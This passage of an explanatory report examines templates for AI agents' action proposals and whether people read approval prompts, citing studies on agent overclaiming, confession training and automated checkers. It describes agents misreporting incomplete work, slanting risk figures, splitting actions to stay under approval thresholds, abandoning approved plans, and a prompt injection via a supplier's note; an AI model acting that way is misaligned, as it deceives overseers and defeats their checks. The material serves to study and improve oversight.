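A fixed template would probably reveal some facts that a free-form proposal leaves out. But AI models fill in open-ended fields unreliably. In one experiment, a model had a section for unresolved problems, but when there was such a problem, it reported none about 70% of the time. Fields that software fills in from records look more promising.

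An AI's action proposals are harder to check than cereal labels. A cereal maker prints the same label on millions of boxes, so a single laboratory test can help every buyer, whereas each proposal is new and may have only one reader. A laboratory can also measure what is on the label, but an agent may write every field of its proposal itself, including its estimate of what could go wrong. The format is easier to enforce for AI, however, because software can reject a proposal with a blank field and block the action until someone approves it. Bank staff can withhold a disclosure form, but an agent can't skip a template if the approval button appears only at the bottom of it.

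### Deleting the old backups

Suppose an agent that manages a company's data storage proposes to delete all backups more than a year old. It writes that this will save $48,000 a year and that the risk is low, since nobody has opened the files in months. All of that may be true. Now suppose the company makes the agent use a template. (The example and its figures are invented.)

| Field | The agent's answer |
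|---|---|
| Irreversible steps | Nobody can recover the files 30 days after deletion |
| Worst plausible loss | $3 million, if the company needs old records in a lawsuit and can't produce them |
| Probability of that loss | 2% a year |
| Alternatives | Do nothing and save nothing; or move the files to slower storage, which saves $30,000 a year and keeps them |
| Not checked | Whether the law requires the company to keep any of these files |

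The deletion would save $48,000 a year, but a 2% chance of losing $3 million has an expected cost of $60,000 a year. On average, the deletion would leave the company $12,000 a year worse off, while slower storage would leave it $30,000 better off. A small company that couldn't survive a $3 million loss should refuse the deletion even if the loss were less likely.

Many people would call a 2% risk low, so the word "low" wasn't false, but it hid the number, much as "common" did in the FDA's handout on mifepristone.

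### How the agent could slant each field

The deletion breaks even when the probability of the loss is 1.6% ($48,000 ÷ $3,000,000). If the agent wrote 1.5% instead of 2%, the expected cost would fall to $45,000 and the proposal would look worthwhile, and nobody could show that 1.5% was wrong. Because "plausible" is open to interpretation, the agent could also keep the 2% and put the worst plausible loss at $2 million, which gives an expected cost of $40,000.

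The other fields also leave room for selective emphasis. Under "irreversible steps", the agent could write that the files remain recoverable for 30 days rather than that they are permanently deleted after 30 days. It could omit slower storage from the alternatives and list only options that nobody would choose. Under "not checked", it could list twelve items and put the legal question ninth.

An agent could also avoid thresholds by splitting up an action. If any loss above $1 million needed a second approver, the agent could split the deletion into four batches, each with a worst-case loss of $750,000. Small serving sizes on food labels can similarly keep reported amounts below a threshold.

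These tactics are inferred, mostly from how firms have handled other formats. An agent wouldn't need to intend any of them. If its developer rewarded it for proposals that people approved, it could learn whatever wording tends to get approval.

### Do models fill in such forms truthfully?

In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested something close to the "not checked" field. Rocchia gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 invented logs of an AI agent's work. In each log, the agent had sent a broad data query that never returned, and the user then asked a question that only the missing data could answer. An honest reply would be that the answer wasn't available yet.

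The model had to answer the user and fill in a form. One form had only a list of findings. The other was much longer and included a section where the model had to list unresolved items or declare that there were none. The model recorded the missing data in 29% of the logs with the longer form and 5% with the shorter one. A second run gave 30% and 6%. The longer form helped, but with it the model still declared that nothing was unresolved in 71% of the logs in the first run and 70% in the second.

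For each log, Rocchia also made a twin in which the query did return. The model correctly declared that nothing was unresolved in 99 of those 100 twins. At these rates, if half of all logs had a gap, 71 out of every 170 such declarations would be false, so seeing one should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a gap only from 50% to 42%.

The form also added nothing for someone who read the model's ordinary answer. In the second run, all 30 forms that recorded the gap came with an answer that mentioned it too. Replacing the form with the sentence "Be honest in your response" seemed to do more. With that sentence, 9% of answers left out the gap, compared with 70% with the longer form and 73% with no extra instruction. Even so, most answers with the honesty instruction mentioned the gap and then answered from the old data anyway.

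Ignorance doesn't explain the failure, because the model answered yes for every log when Rocchia asked it directly whether any query had left data missing. This suggests that a template should include narrow questions, such as "Which queries have not returned?", rather than a general space for problems. But a model that always answered yes would also have passed this check, and Rocchia didn't test narrow questions inside a form. The experiment also used only one model and one scenario, and Rocchia developed the tool that the longer form came from.

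Agents also describe the limits of their own work badly in free text. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models collections of 100 to 519 files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't disclose the gap.

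Some of the undisclosed gaps are clear cases of selective emphasis. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program. That was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and it missed two of the four faults that the researchers had planted. Models can disclose such gaps, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did in another run when it wrote that it had read 74 of 240 mathematical proofs line by line and named the largest unread group as the main gap. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so agents may mislead less often in everyday work.

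But when Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In the cases that users had challenged, most such claims overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside work it had actually done. In one case, an agent tested a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung immediately.

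*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured omissions in the same collection of sessions. Final reports mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Some omission is reasonable, because a typical session had 59 actions and readers don't want a report on every file the agent opened. Which actions the agent leaves out matters more than how many, and this figure doesn't show which ones they were.

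### Rewarding honesty separately

The obvious remedy is to train models to fill in the form honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described a method for this in late 2025. The model gives its main answer and then a second output, called a confession, which OpenAI rewards only for honesty. Nothing the model admits in the confession counts against it during training.

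*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a confession as having two set parts. The model first lists what a good answer should have achieved and judges whether it achieved each item, then reports any uncertainties or conflicts. This is fairly close to an action template, except that the model fills it in after answering.

The researchers argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it cheats. It could also try to trick the grader of its confession, again with a 50% chance of success. But it can easily show how it cheated, so if that grader can confirm a true admission more than half the time, the model does better by admitting it.

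One experiment used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader got worse at noticing broken rules as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In other tests, a newer version of the training made models more likely to admit that misbehaviour had caused them to fail an objective. The exception was a test of whether models underperform on purpose to avoid a restriction. The trained model seemed to do worse there, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which is selective emphasis even in a form designed for honesty.

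*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) found that training GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved cut undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. But models can also make false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B admitted to traits such as inventing citations on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, though it hadn't been trained to have them. Two other models almost never did this. If false reports are common, an approver can't learn much from a true one.

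It is uncertain how far confessions would carry over to proposals. A confession comes after the work and carries no penalty for the model, whereas an agent that honestly writes "2% chance of a $3 million loss" may have its proposal refused. A developer would therefore have to reward accurate fields whether or not the person approves the proposal. Barak and colleagues also found that models more often fail to confess when they are confused than when they have misbehaved deliberately, and they warn that a rigid form may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. Even an honest agent won't list the law on keeping records as unchecked if it never considered that law.

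Training a model to be honest on one kind of task may not make it honest on another, either. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported reducing an earlier model's false claims by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

### Forms compared with free-form explanations

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) compared structured and free-form explanations of what an agent had done. Using the agent's log, a small Google model filled in a detailed form alone, filled it in with software checking each entry, or explained the log directly without a form. The model then turned each completed form into prose, and human evaluators rated about 30 explanations of each kind.

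| How the model produced the explanation | At least partly faithful to the log | Covers the essentials | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form, with software checks | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Form, filled in by the model alone | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| No form | 54% | 73% | 31% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a template. When the model filled in the form alone, its explanations were more often faithful than those written without a form, but they omitted more important information. A format that reduces false statements but increases omissions wouldn't do much against selective emphasis. However, the sample is small, and the researchers didn't test that difference. The model was also explaining another agent's past actions, so it had nothing to gain from slanting its explanations.

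The software checks made the forms much more accurate. For each entry, the model had to cite the place in the log that supported it. If the citation didn't lead to suitable evidence, the software discarded the entry and the item stayed "open". Scored against forms that a person had filled in from the same logs, the checked forms got 82% of the items right and the model's own forms got 6%. The scoring was very strict for both, since one wrong detail made an item count as an error.

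Explicit fields may also have unwanted effects on the reader. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's work found errors faster when the display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also felt more confident but weren't meaningfully more accurate.

### Fields that software can fill

It is probably best to let software fill in whatever it can and leave the agent only the questions that need judgement. The table applies this to the backup proposal. "Tested" means that researchers have measured how AI models handle the item, and "inferred" means that the conclusion rests on evidence from other fields or on reasoning.

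| Field | Who can fill it in or check it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has opened and checked | Software, from the log | Tested: agents often misstate it |
| Files the action would delete | Software, from a trial run that lists them without deleting | Inferred |
| Money spent or saved | Software, from bills and price lists | Inferred from loan forms |
| Irreversible steps | Partly software, from a list of known commands | Inferred |
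| What remains unresolved | Software for a set list of checks, the agent for the rest | Tested in one scenario: the model usually left it out |
| Alternatives | The agent, though software can always add "do nothing" | Inferred |
| Worst loss and its probability | The agent | Inferred from investment forecasts |

With the first field, the statement about 221 modules would have appeared next to a count showing that the agent had opened 136 of them. Rocchia points out that software could reject a declaration that nothing is unresolved whenever the log contains a query with no result.

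Reversibility is hard to judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched for known patterns of irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder, and found them in only 0.3% of about 356,000 actions, few enough that flagging them would be practical. But a list of known patterns would miss some irreversible actions. If an agent shortened the period for which a company keeps backups, it would be changing a setting, not deleting a file, but the old backups would still be lost.

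Poorly worded software output can mislead too. According to *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents that received badly worded results from their tools overclaimed in 62 to 100% of answers, depending on the kind of error. Clear wording cut this to 8% for claims about how much a search had covered, 0% for completeness and 20% for uncertainty. It hardly helped with claims about where an identifier had come from, which were still wrong 94% of the time. Showing the approver the software's own figures would be safer than letting the agent restate them.

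An agent may also not follow the proposal that a person approved. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had announced. The further they departed from the plan, the more their final reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done. Software could reduce this problem by allowing only approved commands, or by listing every departure afterwards.

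Automatic checkers that use language models can cover some claims that simple software can't. Yang and colleagues built one that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that agents trained against such a checker may learn to evade it. The checker also needs a record to compare with, so it can't determine whether the chance of a lawsuit is 2% or 1.5%.

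A company can still test an agent's probabilities as a group. If people approve 500 proposals that each carry a stated 2% chance of a loss, about 10 should lead to losses. If 25 do, the agent's estimates are almost certainly too low. But 20 such proposals would produce only 0.4 losses on average, and refused proposals have no outcomes to count, so a company could wait years to learn anything. Until then, the simplest protection is to print the break-even figure beside the agent's estimate, as in "2%, worthwhile only below 1.6%", so that the approver knows which number to question.

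## Would people read an AI's template or approve without reading?

People would probably read the templates if they saw a few a day, but approve most of them unread if they saw dozens. Users of one popular coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, and in a test most people let a plainly dangerous command through. People look more closely at whole plans, and they decide better when a prompt states the consequences. But in the experiment most similar to this case, people still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best prompt.

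### Permission screens and browser warnings

In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the user could cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each study, only 17% paid attention to the permissions. According to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the permissions existed.

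Browser warnings, which fill the page and interrupt the user, did much better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People clicked through only 7 to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. When the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity, Firefox users clicked through 33% of the warnings and Chrome users 70%.

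Part of that gap arose because Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed its warning again on every visit. Someone who left one faulty site but visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. But design clearly mattered too. When Google later redesigned the Chrome warning to steer people towards leaving, the share who left rose from 37% to 62%.

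Steering people toward one choice suits a warning about a suspicious website, because leaving is usually the safe choice. It suits an approval form less well, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and pushing people to refuse would make the agent useless.

### Why people stop looking

People habituate to on-screen warnings very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, then fell further. A warning that kept changing its appearance held people's attention much better.

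The same thing happened outside the scanner, in a three-week experiment with 102 students. Each weekday the students picked three apps from an online store and saw about five permission warnings. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos. At first the students obeyed 87% of the time. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design obeyed 55% of the time, and those who saw changing designs obeyed 76% of the time. Their caution recovered somewhat after a day's break, which supports keeping warnings for rare cases.

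None of the students came to harm from a bad app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were meaningless. Someone who approves an agent's harmless requests all day may come to the same conclusion about the approval prompts.

This is a problem for templates because a fixed format makes proposals easy to compare but also easy to stop noticing. One compromise that seems worth testing is to keep the fields in place and change a field's appearance only when its content is unusual, such as the first permanent deletion in a month.

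### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, such as requests to run a command. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Even a perfect reader would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them coding work and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

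Anthropic sells an automatic checker that did far better in the same test, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have harmed them, and people guarding their own files may be more careful. But the low stakes can't easily explain why refusals became rarer in longer sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Blockchain News, summarizing another Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. This is a reasonable way to supervise slow work, but it doesn't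 help with a deletion that takes half a second.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest work. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't rule out that the agents were getting better, in which case checking them less would be sensible.

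*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, since few people like to describe themselves as careless.

Part of the problem is that prompts are too frequent and often leave out the consequences of approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script.

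### Does a better prompt help?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of a template. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

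Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

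Most of the improvement came from showing people the missing facts, as it did with the drug facts box. Arranging those facts well may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the plausible effects range from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise.

This is encouraging for templates, but employees may read much less carefully than the volunteers did. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to get bored, and half the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. An employee might see one unsafe proposal in several hundred.

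People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is closer to an action proposal than a permission request is, so this is probably the best sign that people would read a template. But people can reject a plan because they want something else, which takes less skill than spotting a hidden danger. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users helped repair imperfect plans but misjudged how far to trust an agent when a poor plan read plausibly. A small study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), found that explanations made people better at evaluating AI-written plans. Letting the model refine its plan appeared to raise their trust without improving their judgement.

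### Sorting proposals by stakes

In the earlier example of the accumulation problem, reading 60 proposals a day took two hours. Now suppose that software sorts them first. (The numbers are invented.)

| Type of proposal | Number | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo: the agent goes ahead and logs it | 45 | None | 0 minutes |
| Moderate: a quick look | 12 | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
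| Costly or irreversible: a full reading | 3 | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |

Two hours become ten minutes. The person could spend ten minutes on each serious proposal instead of two and still finish in 34.

Many people already decide informally which requests to check closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves all his own coding to the automatic checker but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams.

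A serious proposal could be misclassified and go unread. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort agents' tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation, blocking a category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so errors may be rarer in ordinary use, but the test contained no tools with descriptions written to mislead.

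To estimate the effect of such errors, suppose that 15 of the serious proposals in a year are harmful. Suppose also that a person who reads proposals properly catches 80% of the harmful ones, while a person who skims catches 13.6%, the same rate as Anthropic's testers.

| How the person works | Harmful proposals they see | Caught in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 60 properly every day | 15 | 12 |
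| Reads only what the software flags | 13 | 10 |
| Skims all 60 | 15 | 2 |

With sorting, a reviewer catches two fewer bad proposals than someone who stays alert for two hours every day, but eight more than someone who skims. The evidence so far suggests that skimming is more realistic. But these counts ignore how much harm each miss does, and one of the two extra misses could be the deletion that ruins the company. It would be safer to send every irreversible action to a person, whatever its estimated cost. The agent also shouldn't supply the figures that determine which pile a proposal goes into, because its proposals may then end up just under the threshold, as Chilean cereals did.

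Yan's experiment with users gives reason not to expect too much from shorter queues. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven. For another group, an AI reviewer let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the request. This group approved 46% of the seven.

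So fewer prompts didn't lead to more refusals. The prompts described each action but didn't say why the reviewer had referred it, which might have helped. People may also have wanted some of the extra actions, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

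### Would a trained employee read more carefully?

It is reasonable to expect employees who approve an agent's actions to read more than shoppers looking at food labels. The employees may have training, time set aside for the job and a boss who will ask what went wrong, while a shopper who ignores a label isn't accountable to anyone.

The limited evidence points the other way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, nearly the same as the 67% among everyone else. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% and 43%). Developers of safety-critical systems were also more likely to do it for most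 types of action. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found hints of the same pattern, as people who seemed more technically skilled often clicked through more warnings.

Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, although the link with awareness remained after adjustment for how much people used agents. None of these studies tested accountability. A company that planted harmful proposals and told each approver how many they had caught might get much better results than a survey of current habits suggests.

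One finding from Wu and colleagues does favour templates. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands. Having something concrete to check may prompt people to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to refuse risky actions.

Comparable fields might also help, since borrowers in Mexico and Peru chose much better with standardized statements. But those borrowers were comparing several loans, while an approver usually sees one proposal at a time. Comparable fields would be more useful for someone reviewing a month of proposals together, or for software that can print "ten times larger than any deletion this year" beside the relevant field.

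### Letting another AI read every form

An AI reader doesn't get bored, so 60 forms a day are no harder for it than five. In Anthropic's test, the automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. Anthropic made the checker the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar option, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as handing the final approval of borderline cases to a separate reviewer agent.

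Deliberate attacks are a tougher test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the checker missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, it missed 7%.

The main worry is that the checker will make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose each misses one danger in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one danger in a hundred gets past both, but if they always miss the same ones, one in ten still gets through. Two models that learned from similar data, perhaps at the same company, could easily miss the same dangers. This argument is based on how developers build models, though, and the size of the overlap is uncertain.

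Anthropic's figures show that the checker and people tended to miss the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed, compared with 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. They did worse on the commands that needed a second reader, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming to anyone. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

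A checker is more likely to make different mistakes if it has different information. One that reads only the template can't detect what the agent left out, except where the form contradicts itself. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built doesn't use the agent's account and instead traces where each file came from. It caught 89% of all violations and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps, but that 86% fell to 64% when the records were incomplete. The researchers suggest that when the monitor lacks evidence, it should send the case to a person and state the gap, instead of silently blocking the action.

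Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Six extra catches in 1,053 sessions are weak evidence for that advice, but the testers were clicking through many routine prompts. Reviewing three serious proposals a day, each shown for a reason, is much easier.
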